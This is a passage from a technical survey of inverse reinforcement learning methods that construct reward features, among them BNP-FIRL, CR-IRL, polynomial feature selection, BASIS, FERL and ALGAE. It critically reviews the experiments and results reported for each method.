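They followed the driver model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), in which drivers head for a known destination and choose roads according to their preferences. A state is a road segment, and an action is the choice of the next segment at an intersection. Each trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, with a reward of zero at the destination and negative rewards everywhere else. All trips share the same composite features and weights.

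The atomic features describe the type of road (4 features), the speed limit (4), the number of lanes (3), whether the road is one-way (1) and the angle of the turn (6). These 18 features allow about 390 million conjunctions.

Choi and Kim trained each method on four fifths of the trips and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. For each test trip, they computed a path from the origin to the destination. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance that the path covers on the correct roads.

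The two simple baselines were the shortest path and a heuristic that gives lower costs to features drivers encountered more often. The two linear IRL methods, maximum entropy IRL and MAP-BIRL, received all the atomic features unchanged. MAP-BIRL uses the same softmax likelihood as BNP-FIRL and searches for the single most probable set of weights.

| Method | Turn accuracy, % | Route accuracy, % | Standard errors (turn, route) |
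|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 | 0.14, 0.21 |
| Counting heuristic | 83.79 | 43.42 | 0.21, 0.23 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.27 | 42.80 | 0.67, 1.07 |
| MAP-BIRL | 84.97 | 46.87 | 0.58, 0.92 |
| BNP-FIRL, best sample | 86.22 | 48.42 | 0.24, 0.54 |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28 | 48.70 | 0.18, 0.70 |

BNP-FIRL came first on both measures, but it beat MAP-BIRL by only 1.31 percentage points on turns and 1.83 on routes. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, these gains are about 2.2 and 1.6 times their standard errors, which is weak evidence from only five test sets. MAP-BIRL, which uses a weighted sum of the supplied features, achieved 86% of BNP-FIRL's improvement over the shortest path on turns and 88% on routes, so a weighted sum was nearly enough on these data.

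Some of the remaining gain may come from a feature missing from the supplied list. Choi and Kim required negative weights, and the list had "one-way" but not "two-way", so a linear method under that constraint could penalize one-way streets but not favor them. BNP-FIRL can negate "one-way", and two of its nine formulas do. If MAP-BIRL worked under the same constraint, a person could have fixed this by adding "two-way" as an atomic feature.

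Choi and Kim also did not run FIRL or GPIRL, the other methods that construct nonlinear rewards, on the taxi data because it was not straightforward to adapt them to many MDPs that share the same reward features. In FIRL's quadratic program, for example, the value of a road segment depends on the destination, so the 400 trips in a training set would need about eight million values. The taxi study therefore compares constructed features only with unchanged ones.

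Drivers often choose different routes between the same places, so a route accuracy below 50% is less poor than it sounds. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than 8 students chose the same route in any situation, and only 6 kept to one route regardless of the time of day or the weather. The taxi model has a single reward for ten drivers and no information about time or traffic. It also learned from far less data than Ziebart and colleagues' own model, which they trained on more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers.

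The tests used the same ten drivers and the same city for training and testing, so they don't show whether the learned preferences would carry over to another city.

### Reading the taxi formulas

The best sample from the taxi data contains nine composite features.

| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| hard left turn | −2.40 |
| highway, not secondary street, not below 20 mph, not a soft right turn, not straight | −1.98 |
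| above 40 mph | −1.38 |
| not highway, not one-way | −0.41 |
| highway | −0.27 |
| not straight | −0.24 |
| not below 20 mph, not 2 lanes, not one-way | −0.21 |
| 20–30 mph | −0.12 |
| primary street | −0.11 |

Choi and Kim find the list fairly intuitive. Drivers avoid hard left turns most of all. They also avoid turning on a highway, except for a soft right, which Choi and Kim interpret as taking an exit. They seem to prefer primary streets and roads with a speed limit of 20–30 mph to highways and fast roads, which makes sense for trips of about two miles.

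As in objectworld, the weights make sense only when added up. On a two-way, two-lane primary street with a limit of 25 mph, driving straight costs 0.41 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.64 per segment. Any turn adds 0.24, and a hard left adds another 2.40, for a total of 3.28. A hard left therefore adds about as much cost as four more segments straight ahead.

The same sums also favour routes that few drivers would take. A U-turn on this street adds only the 0.24 penalty for any turn. Going straight through the intersection, making a U-turn and then taking a hard right puts the taxi on the same road as a hard left, for a total penalty of 0.64 + 0.88 + 0.88 = 2.40 instead of 3.28. An optimal driver with this reward would take the detour wherever the road network allows the U-turn. Driving straight along a one-way secondary street with a limit of 30–40 mph carries no penalty, because none of the nine formulas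 holds there, although the model was meant to penalise every segment before the destination.

The costs also apply per segment, not per mile, since the composite features are either 0 or 1. If highway segments are longer than city blocks, a mile of highway could have a lower cost than the weights suggest. The formulas show which properties helped to predict the routes, but we would also need the segment lengths to conclude that drivers dislike highways.

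On the taxi data, BNP-FIRL lost little accuracy when it planned with the best sample, whose reward formulas a person could read, instead of the average reward. The best sample scored 0.06 points lower on turns and 0.28 points lower on routes, and both gaps were smaller than the standard errors.

### Tests by other researchers

Karan Budhraja and Tim Oates, in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite on small grids, where the average reward matched the expert's actions significantly better than the best sample. They used KAIST AIPR Lab's released code, but on a different kind of task. Each cell of a 16 × 16 grid had its own random reward, and the atomic features gave only the cell's row and column. The main tests used at most 8 demonstrations of 4 steps each, so the algorithms had no more than 32 recorded steps to learn from for 256 cells. The score was the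 misprediction rate, which is 0.8 for an agent that chooses at random among the five actions.

They write that BNP-FIRL was consistently better than GPIRL, but their graphs show more mixed results. They tested ordinary MDPs and linearly solvable ones, in which the agent is penalized for steering away from how it would move without control, each with and without random action failures. BNP-FIRL did better in both linearly solvable settings. In ordinary MDPs, the two methods performed similarly when actions could fail, and GPIRL did better when they couldn't.

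Budhraja and Oates mainly wanted to improve the last step of BNP-FIRL, which averages the sampled rewards. They instead used a neural network to combine the samples into one reward for each state. A genetic algorithm called NEAT evolved the network, starting without hidden neurons and adding neurons and connections over the generations. It favoured networks whose policies matched the demonstrated actions, giving 1 point for the demonstrated direction, −1 for the opposite direction and 0 for anything else.

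The network and the plain average performed about equally well on random grids. Budhraja and Oates then suspected that the network would help when the reward had several peaks, so they placed one to four goals on a 4 × 4 grid and averaged 1,000 runs for each number of goals.

| Number of goals | Misprediction, plain average | Misprediction, evolved network | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.0004 |
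| 2 | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.391 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.467 | 0.00004 |

The network was worse with one goal and better with three or four. On a 16 × 16 grid with a goal in each corner, it reduced misprediction from 0.307 to 0.267. The gains are modest, and Budhraja and Oates measured them only in the environments used for learning. If the model is correct and the sampler has run long enough, planning with the posterior mean reward maximises expected value, but not necessarily the number of matching actions. The network may therefore have done better because it optimised something closer to misprediction, or because the samples were poor.

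*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a harder case for logical formulas. Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondrúška and Ingmar Posner designed binaryworld, a grid whose cells are randomly blue or red. Each state has nine atomic features, the colours of the cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Their neural network learned this rule, while BNP-FIRL did comparatively poorly.

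The researchers say BNP-FIRL would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions, one for each pattern of colours. In fact 252 are enough, because 126 patterns have four blue cells, another 126 have five, and the rest need no formula. That is still far too many for BNP-FIRL, whose prior expects about 2.8 composite features with α = 1 and nine atomic features. Nine formulas of one test each can express a reward that rises steadily with the number of blue cells, but "exactly four" depends on all nine cells at once, so no short conjunction is useful for representing it. Binaryworld was designed to have this property, so it doesn't show how often real rewards have it.

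Neither of these studies repeated Choi and Kim's experiments. For objectworld, Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the 2013 result that BNP-FIRL performs about as well as GPIRL and run only the other methods. Later comparisons sometimes leave BNP-FIRL out. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses tests much like those in the 2013 paper, with a 32 × 32 objectworld, a simulated highway and drivers' route choices, but compares its method only with maximum entropy IRL and GPIRL. The paper leaves out FIRL because GPIRL had outperformed it, but that reason doesn't apply to BNP-FIRL.

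*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds on a different nonparametric method by Choi and Kim, for demonstrations from several experts. That method uses the data to determine how many different rewards the experts have, while BNP-FIRL uses them to determine how many features one reward has. The taxi study fitted one reward to ten drivers, so it could have used both methods.

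## Features computed from raw states or from the expert's policy

FIRL and BNP-FIRL can only combine atomic features that a person has listed. Some later methods don't need such a list. Compatible Reward IRL (CR-IRL) derives reward features from a model of the expert's behaviour, while Baimukashev and colleagues generate simple functions of the raw state and keep those that pass a statistical test. Neither method needs the transition probabilities as input, but Baimukashev and colleagues need a simulator to train an agent.

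### Value functions the expert could be maximising

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) introduced CR-IRL. The method uses a family of policies π_θ(a | s), which give the probability of action a in state s for parameters θ. It chooses the θ that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, then looks for rewards under which this fitted policy is the best in its family.

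Let J(θ) be the policy's expected discounted reward and d(s, a) the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the same policy afterwards. The gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = Σ d(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. The factor ∇log π_θ(a | s) gives the proportion by which an action becomes more or less likely when the parameters change slightly. If the policy is the best in its family, no small change can improve it, so the gradient is zero.

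The demonstrations provide everything in this equation except Q. The fitted policy gives ∇log π_θ, and CR-IRL estimates d by counting the expert's visits to each state, giving later visits less weight. Setting the gradient to zero therefore puts one linear constraint on Q for each policy parameter. Singular value decomposition gives basis functions that satisfy these constraints. Every Q that the expert's policy could be maximising is a weighted sum of these functions.

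To turn the basis functions into reward features, CR-IRL subtracts from each its average over the expert's actions in the same state, V(s) = Σₐ π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a). Potential shaping justifies this step, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With the expert's own value function V as the potential, the expected shaped reward is

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This difference, the advantage, shows how much better an action is than the expert's average behaviour in that state.

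### A case with one policy parameter

Suppose an expert faces one of two situations, each half of the time, and turns left or right. Either turn ends the task. The expert turns right 75% of the time in situation 1 and 90% of the time in situation 2. A policy with a single parameter θ fits this exactly if its log-odds of turning right are θ in situation 1 and 2θ in situation 2, with θ = ln 3.

| Situation and action | Probability | ∇log π | d | Reward feature |
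|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.24 |
| 1, left | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.72 |
| 2, right | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
| 2, left | 0.10 | −1.80 | 0.050 | −0.90 |

Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which turning right is better than turning left in each situation. Multiplying ∇log π by d and adding up gives the constraint

0.09375 g₁ + 0.09 g₂ = 0.

With g₂ = 1, g₁ must be −0.96. Subtracting the average in each situation gives the last column of the table, which is the only reward feature up to scale and sign.

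A zero gradient can also occur at a minimum, so the signs need a second-derivative test. With the signs in the table, the second derivative of J at θ = ln 3 is about −0.1, so the expert's policy is a maximum. Reversing the signs would make it a minimum.

This reward favours turning left in situation 1, although the expert turned right there three times out of four. The expert's policy has only one parameter, so it cannot turn left more often in situation 1 without also doing so in situation 2, where turning left is a mistake. Turning right 75% of the time in situation 1 is the best compromise. An agent free to treat the situations separately would always turn left in situation 1. Under the softmax model with η = 1, turning right is instead better in both situations, by 1.10 in situation 1 and 2.20 in situation 2, and the left turns are noise.

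If the policy had a separate parameter for each situation, both gaps would have to be zero. All the remaining value functions would then give the two actions the same value, so subtracting the average would leave no reward features. Metelli and colleagues describe this trade-off with the policy rank, the number of independent directions in which the parameters can change the action probabilities. The rank is at most |S||A| − |S|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. A higher rank rules out more rewards, but Metelli and colleagues expect policies with many parameters to overfit and simpler ones to generalise better.

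### Choosing the reward that punishes deviations most

In real problems, many reward features remain, and CR-IRL has to combine them into one reward. It favors a reward under which small changes to the expert's policy greatly reduce the expected return J. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the policy parameters, measures this sensitivity. Its eigenvalues show how sharply J curves in different directions, and they are all negative at a clear maximum.

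One could choose weights that make the largest eigenvalue as negative as possible, but this takes an expensive optimisation. It also fails if some parameters have no effect on the expected reward, because their eigenvalues are always zero. Metelli and colleagues therefore use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, and a shortcut:

1. Scale the features so that they are comparable, and compute a Hessian for each.
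2. Discard features whose Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and reverse the sign of those that have a minimum at the expert's policy.
3. Weight each remaining feature in proportion to minus its trace.

Two features with traces of −3 and −4 get weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The shortcut can miss the best reward because a discarded feature might have been useful in combination with others. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same shortcut to experts that choose among options, which are subroutines lasting several steps.

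The preference for sharp maxima is an added assumption. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that an expert's policy reveals nothing about how good other policies are, so demonstrations cannot show how heavily a reward should penalize deviations. It grades a reward's compatibility with the demonstrations by how close to optimal the reward makes the expert's behaviour, rather than asking only whether the expert is optimal. It then treats learning from demonstrations as a problem of classifying rewards by their compatibility.

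### Learning faster than with the true reward

Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL in three environments. In the taxi task, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. It earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 per step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories from a softmax expert and repeated the test with an expert that chose at random 10% of the time. New agents trained by trial and error learned faster with CR-IRL's reward than with the true reward, whether or not the expert was noisy. Copying the expert's actions directly was very sensitive to the noise.

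They also gave CR-IRL's features to maximum entropy IRL and to an apprenticeship method that uses linear programming. Both did worse, partly because they had to estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations.

The other two environments have continuous states, so CR-IRL computes its features at the recorded states and actions and interpolates between the nearest ones. The first was a one-dimensional control problem in which the expert's action is a constant K times the state, plus noise. With 20 trajectories, the learner's K approached the expert's faster and got closer to it with CR-IRL's reward than with the true reward. CR-IRL also did better than GIRL, an earlier gradient method with fixed features, even when GIRL used the squares of the state and the action. The second was a car that has to get up a hill, with an expert that acted at random 10% of the time. Again with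 20 trajectories, the learner improved faster with CR-IRL's reward than with the original reward, and CR-IRL did better than copying the expert.

An inferred reward can beat the true one because learning speed depends on how a reward spreads credit across steps. The taxi's true reward gives its only bonus at the end of the trip, while an advantage gives feedback immediately after each step. Metelli explains in his master's thesis of the same title (2017) that shaping a reward with the optimal value function makes the optimal value zero in every state, so the agent doesn't have to learn how much future rewards are worth.

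The same property makes transfer doubtful, because the shaping term is tied to the original environment. A NIPS reviewer of *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) raised this objection in a published review, suspecting that the features overfit the training data and asking how the method goes beyond copying. All three of the paper's experiments test the reward in the environment that produced the demonstrations, so they don't resolve the objection.

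The reviewer also thought the taxi comparison was unfair because CR-IRL used the same policy family that generated the data. The published paper includes results for behavioral cloning with that family too. But CR-IRL still started from the right family, and in practice nobody knows a human expert's policy family.

CR-IRL's reward is also undefined for actions the expert never took. Metelli and colleagues suggest giving these actions a large negative reward. This penalty by itself pushes an agent back towards the demonstrations.

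CR-IRL therefore moves part of the hand design from the reward to the policy. The taxi policy used the taxi's location, the passenger's location, the destination and whether the passenger was on board, and whoever designed it had to know that these four properties were enough to describe the expert. The policy had 240 parameters, 40 for each of the six actions, and Metelli gives its rank as 195 without noise and 185 with it.

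### Polynomial terms as candidate features

Baimukashev and colleagues work on simulated machines whose states are lists of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. Their candidate features are polynomial terms of these numbers. The first of their 2024 papers uses single numbers and products of two. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* adds products of three, so a state with 17 numbers has 17 + 153 + 969 = 1,139 candidates. A product of yes/no variables is a logical "and", so such terms could also express the objectworld reward.

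They chose polynomials because maximum entropy IRL adjusts the reward weights until the learner's average features equal the expert's. If the features include a variable and its square, the learner must match both the mean and the variance of that variable. For example, if the expert's speed averages 3 and its squared speed averages 10, the variance is 10 − 3² = 1 for both the expert and the learner. Adding products of different variables makes the learner match covariances too, and adding third-order terms makes it match skewness.

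Using every candidate invites chance correlations, so the method selects a few before it fits any weights. Under the maximum entropy model, a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z is the same for all trajectories. If φₖ(τ) is the total of term k along the trajectory and θₖ is its weight, then

log P(τ) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(τ) − log Z.

The more reward a trajectory earns, the more probable it is. If a reward term has a large weight, its total over a trajectory should therefore usually vary with the trajectory's log probability. The true rewards are unknown, but one can estimate how probable each demonstration is by comparing it with the others.

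The researchers do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded state and averages the curves. States in crowded regions get a high probability, and isolated states a low one. The first paper multiplies the probabilities of the states in a trajectory as if they were independent. The second takes account of the order of the states:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)].

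The method then scores each term separately with an F-statistic. If a term's total has correlation r with log P over N trajectories, its score is F = r²(N − 2)/(1 − r²). With 150 trajectories, a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of about 49, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 1.5. The method keeps the highest-scoring terms and fits their weights by maximum entropy IRL. In each round, it trains an agent on the current reward, compares the agent's average features with the expert's, and adjusts the weights.

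Even if none of the 1,139 candidate terms mattered, about 57 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. In the second paper, the researchers therefore add cross-validation and some trajectories from a briefly trained agent. They label these trajectories with values from the bottom tenth of the expert's log probabilities, which favours terms that distinguish skilled from clumsy behaviour. Because the method scores each term alone, it can still miss one that matters only in combination with others.

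### When a probable trajectory is not a rewarding one

The selection step relies on common behaviour being rewarding. This assumption can fail even with a perfect expert. A driver who sits in the same traffic jam every morning on the way to work produces many similar states in the jam, but does not want to be there.

The equation for log P also ignores the random effects of actions, which can make a trajectory improbable however much reward it earned. The researchers started their demonstrations from random states, so a trajectory's probability depends on how unusual its starting state was. Density estimates are also imprecise in many dimensions. For a robot with 17 state variables, the second paper has to estimate a 34-dimensional density over pairs of states.

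CartPole, a task in the first paper, shows another way probability can fail to reflect reward. The agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step while the pole is upright. The benchmark agent earns 500 points in every run. Under the maximum entropy model, runs that earn the same reward are equally probable, so differences in density between these runs give no information about the reward. Yet the selected terms worked much better than the alternatives, as the table shows.

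| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| Selected by the method | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark agent trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The scores are average returns under the true reward over 10 test runs. The method probably succeeded in CartPole because its terms describe the states the expert usually visits, and a learner that matches the expert's averages for those terms also keeps the pole upright, even if the terms are not what the expert is rewarded for.

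Selection clearly helped only in CartPole. In Acrobot, where two linked rods have to swing up to a certain height, using all the candidates worked slightly better, and in Pendulum the hand-picked features did. In these two tasks, the learner's state visits matched the expert's considerably better with the selected terms than with the full set, although the returns were similar.

### Ten to twenty terms on simulated robots

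The second paper tests the method on four simulated robots that have to move forward. The true rewards favour distance travelled and penalise high torques, but the robots' states include neither, so the learned reward has to use related quantities such as velocity. The experts were agents trained on the true rewards, and each provided 150 trajectories, or 100 for Hopper. The table shows average returns under the true reward, with standard deviations in brackets.

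| Robot | State variables only | Hand-picked | Selected by the method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,681 (1,000) | 1,095 (552) | 2,236 (987) | 1,970 (938) |
| Hopper | 1,222 (606) | 975 (382) | 2,110 (198) | 2,901 (16) |
| Walker2d | 1,157 (383) | 1,233 (209) | 3,108 (296) | 4,242 (31) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 (904) | 4,991 (149) | 5,514 (204) | 6,806 (113) |

The clearest gain is on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where the selected terms reach 73% of the expert's return, compared with 29% for the hand-picked ones. On HalfCheetah, the selected terms reach 81% and the hand-picked ones reach 73%. On Ant, the learner seems to beat its expert, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

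The comparison with hand-picked features is weak because the same researchers designed several sets and kept the best, so the result depends on how good their guesses were. In the first paper, their hand-picked features scored −500 in Acrobot, no better than the state variables alone. An engineer with years of experience on walking robots might have done better. The second paper's comparison also leaves out the full set of candidates, which had worked in two of the three earlier tasks. The improvement over the state variables is more convincing because it shows that products of variables help and does not depend on who picked the features.

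The researchers also compared their method with two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, which train a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and use its output as a reward. On Walker2d, GAIL's return was 872 and AIRL's was 1,856. On HalfCheetah, AIRL came close to the new method, with 5,264 against 5,514. Both had negative returns on Ant, which suggests they had not learned to walk. The researchers say adversarial methods need a lot of data, so these results are evidence only about small data sets.

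The learned polynomial rewards have 12 terms for HalfCheetah, 16 for Walker2d, 10 for Hopper and 20 for Ant. The researchers give 609 parameters for the neural reward in all four cases. A network with 17 inputs and one layer of 32 hidden units has 609 parameters, which matches the 17 state variables of HalfCheetah and Walker2d. If the network takes only the state as input, it would need 417 parameters for Hopper's 11 variables and 929 for Ant's 27. The polynomial reward is much smaller in every case.

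### Reading and editing a polynomial reward

A short reward formula is easier to inspect. The largest weight in HalfCheetah's formula is 1.59, on the forward velocity s₈. The formula also applies a penalty of 1.24 to the square of another velocity, s₉, which the researchers interpret as unwanted rotation. Over 150 trajectories, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one, so it accounts for about 61% of the variation in the true reward.

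Other terms are harder to understand. The formula includes 1.03 s₁₀² s₅ and −0.83 s₀ s₂ s₆, and the effect of forward velocity depends on three other variables. The researchers scaled each variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A robot with s₁₀ at 3 and s₅ at 2 would get about 18.5 from the first of these terms, as much as it would get from moving almost 12 standard deviations faster than average. Training guards against this on the original robot, because the method lowers a term's weight if the learner collects more of it than the expert did. But this correction would be missing if someone used the finished reward on a different robot.

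The second paper argues that a reward that depends only on states is robust to changes in how the environment responds to actions. It cites earlier work for this claim but does not test it, since its experiments change only the starting states.

The researchers also edited the reward by doubling or halving the coefficient of the velocity term. As expected, the robot's average forward velocity rose from 0.12 to 0.17 with the doubled coefficient and fell to 0.09 with the halved one. However, the standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.18, so the effect was not precise.

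The method does without a list of atomic features only where the state variables are already meaningful, as in simulators designed to report joint angles and velocities. In objectworld, the raw state is a row and a column, and polynomials of these would not transfer to a new map. The researchers name images as a limitation because single pixels are poor building blocks, and they suggest learning a compact description of the image first. They had not yet tried the method on real robots or with human demonstrations.

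### BASIS: learning the features from other tasks

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) learns the features from other tasks. Its method, BASIS, first trains an agent on several tasks with known rewards in the same environment. One neural network learns features φ of a situation, which are shared across tasks, and each task has its own weights w, giving the reward φ·w. A second network learns successor features ψ, the discounted sum of future φ, so the value of an action is ψ·w.

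When demonstrations of a new task arrive, BASIS keeps φ and starts w at the average of the old weights. It then adjusts w and ψ until the softmax model makes the expert's actions probable and ψ agrees with φ. BASIS can work directly on images because the network learns during practice which features to extract from them.

In one test, an agent practised picking one kind of fruit per task, and the demonstrator then preferred red fruit 80% of the time and orange fruit 20%. BASIS predicted the rewards better after 100 demonstrations than three competing methods did after 1,000. However, even after 10,000 demonstrations, its return was 15 points below the expert's return of 40. In this test and two driving simulations, BASIS beat its competitors' best results with less than a third of the demonstrations. "Demonstration" may mean a single recorded step here, since the pseudocode uses the word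 that way.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a version without the practice tasks. It did well in the fruit and simulated highway environments but poorly at the roundabout, which was the hardest, so the practice mattered most there.

BASIS doesn't need a list of features, but someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrations, along with their rewards. If the expert cares about something that none of the practice tasks rewarded, φ may not represent it.

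## Features supplied by people or language models during learning

In feature-expansive reward learning (FERL), a robot starts with some features, and a person teaches it another during learning when the existing ones cannot explain the person's corrections. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, and Bobu and colleagues later extended it to rewards that a person teaches from scratch.

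FERL learns features from one kind of input and their weights from another, because a demonstration mixes information about which features matter with information about how much they matter. For example, a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop may want to keep the cup away from the laptop. But the person may also happen to have kept the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths.

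### Detecting that a feature is missing

The arm plans a path under its current reward and follows it. If the person pushes the arm, the software spreads the push over the rest of the path and treats the changed path as the one the person wants. It then computes its confidence that the existing features can explain the push:

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a∗‖²),

where a is the person's push and a∗ is the most efficient push that would have given the path the same feature totals.

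Suppose the robot's only feature is its height above the table. A straight downward push changes the height about as efficiently as possible, so a is close to a∗ and the confidence is high. A sideways push away from a laptop doesn't change the height, and the most efficient way to leave the height unchanged is not to push at all, so a∗ is zero and the confidence is low. If the confidence falls below a threshold, which Bobu and colleagues set to 0.1 without much tuning, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a feature. Otherwise it only adjusts its weights.

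When the person gives a full demonstration instead of a push, β can serve as η in the softmax model. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update a joint distribution over the weights and β. If no weights make the demonstration look nearly optimal, low values of β become more probable. The researchers used only pushes in their implementation. A clumsy push also wastes effort, so the test can report a missing feature when there is none.

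### Feature traces

To teach a feature, the person gives several feature traces, which are sequences of states along which the feature's value only falls. For the laptop, the person holds the arm's gripper directly above it and moves the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same from other heights and in other directions. Bobu and colleagues preferred traces to numerical ratings because people are unreliable at giving precise numbers and learning a feature would take a great many ratings.

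A small neural network learns the feature φ from the raw state. Of any two states on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. The predicted probability that φ is higher in state s than in state s′ is

P(s, s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

and training minimises the sum of −log P(s, s′) over all pairs in which s comes first. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 such pairs.

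These pairs determine only the order of states within each trace. The feature might fall from 5 to 3 along one trace and from 2 to 0 along another, although both start right above the laptop. Training therefore also pairs the first states of different traces with each other, and does the same for the last states. It moves P towards 0.5 for these equal pairs. Ten traces of average length give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equal pairs, so the researchers repeated the equal pairs and gave their loss ten times the weight.

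Some features have no path along which they fall steadily from their highest value to their lowest. One feature in the experiments had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values in the space between them. In such cases, the person can also specify that a trace starts or ends at an intermediate value, such as 80% of the maximum.

### Refitting the reward

The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the software returns to the push that the old features could not explain. The features in these experiments mark things to avoid, so their weighted sum acts as a cost. The update is the same as MMP's, but without the margin and the penalty on large weights, and with the changed path in place of the demonstrated one. If the laptop feature adds up to 8 on the planned path and 3 on the changed one, its weight rises by 5α, where α is the step size, and the next plan keeps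 farther from the laptop. Each push changes only the weight of the feature whose total changed most, which is the new feature right after a lesson.

If the robot has no features, the person teaches them one at a time and then gives a few full demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only to fit the weights, so they have to determine just one number per feature.

### Robot-arm experiments and a study with twelve users

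Bobu and colleagues first tested the learned features directly on a seven-joint JACO arm. An expert taught six features whose true formulas the researchers knew, such as height above the table, distance from a laptop, and a rule to keep three times as far from a person's front as from their side. The researchers compared each learned feature with its formula at 10,000 random arm positions. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features, but more complex features needed more.

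The network captured the fine detail of the feature for two objects and the space between them when the researchers gave it only the nine relevant position coordinates, but never when it received all 27. Adding the gripper's orientation to the positions made some features worse, because the network relied on chance correlations. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientations. An automatic rule made this choice correctly about 85% of the time, so somebody still had to decide which part of the state a feature could depend on, or accept the rule's errors.

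Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features, with ten traces each, after a ten-minute practice session. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The errors of their features were far lower than those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from those of an expert's features (p = 0.096), though a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference. The researchers had described the three features to the participants beforehand, whereas in real use people have to work out for themselves which feature is missing.

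The baseline for the full reward was a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, in which a neural network computes the reward from the raw state. When only one feature was missing, this network also received the features the robot already had. The researchers scored each reward by its squared difference from the true one at the 10,000 positions, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Who taught FERL's features | Baseline's demonstrations | Closer to the true reward |
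|---|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | expert, real arm | up to 10, by an expert | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
| One feature missing | study participants, simulator | by an expert, real arm | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
| One to three features from scratch | expert, real arm | up to 10 per feature, by an expert | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
| One to three features from scratch | study participants, simulator | by an expert, real arm | no significant difference |

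The baseline had more data than FERL. For three features, FERL used 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states), while the baseline used 30 demonstrations (about 1,920 states). In the tests with one missing feature, extra demonstrations did not steadily improve the baseline.

FERL's lead is smaller when measured by behaviour. The researchers planned paths for 100 start and goal pairs under each learned reward and scored them with the true reward. When the reward depended on a single simple feature, the two methods did equally well. On the harder from-scratch tasks, FERL's paths were modestly better. The paper reports p = 0.0097, but its F statistic of 5.75 corresponds to about 0.017.

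The participants' features helped when only one was missing, but not when the whole reward consisted of them. Each feature adds its own errors, and several participants complained about working with a mouse. The comparison also favored the baseline over FERL, because an expert had recorded all of the baseline's data on the real arm. Even so, the result shows that a badly taught feature can cancel the benefit of teaching features separately.

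### ALGAE: asking a language model what is missing

With FERL, a person gives about ten traces for each new feature. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, let a language model propose the feature instead. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a few demonstrations, an initial list of features and a short text about the task and its surroundings. It then repeats five steps:

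1. Plan the best path under the current reward.
2. Give the language model the demonstrated path, the planned path and the names of the current features, and ask for the one feature that best explains why the demonstration was better.
3. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from the raw state, and add the feature to the list.
4. Fit the weights of all the features with maximum entropy IRL.
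5. Plan again, and stop if the new path is close enough to the demonstrated one.

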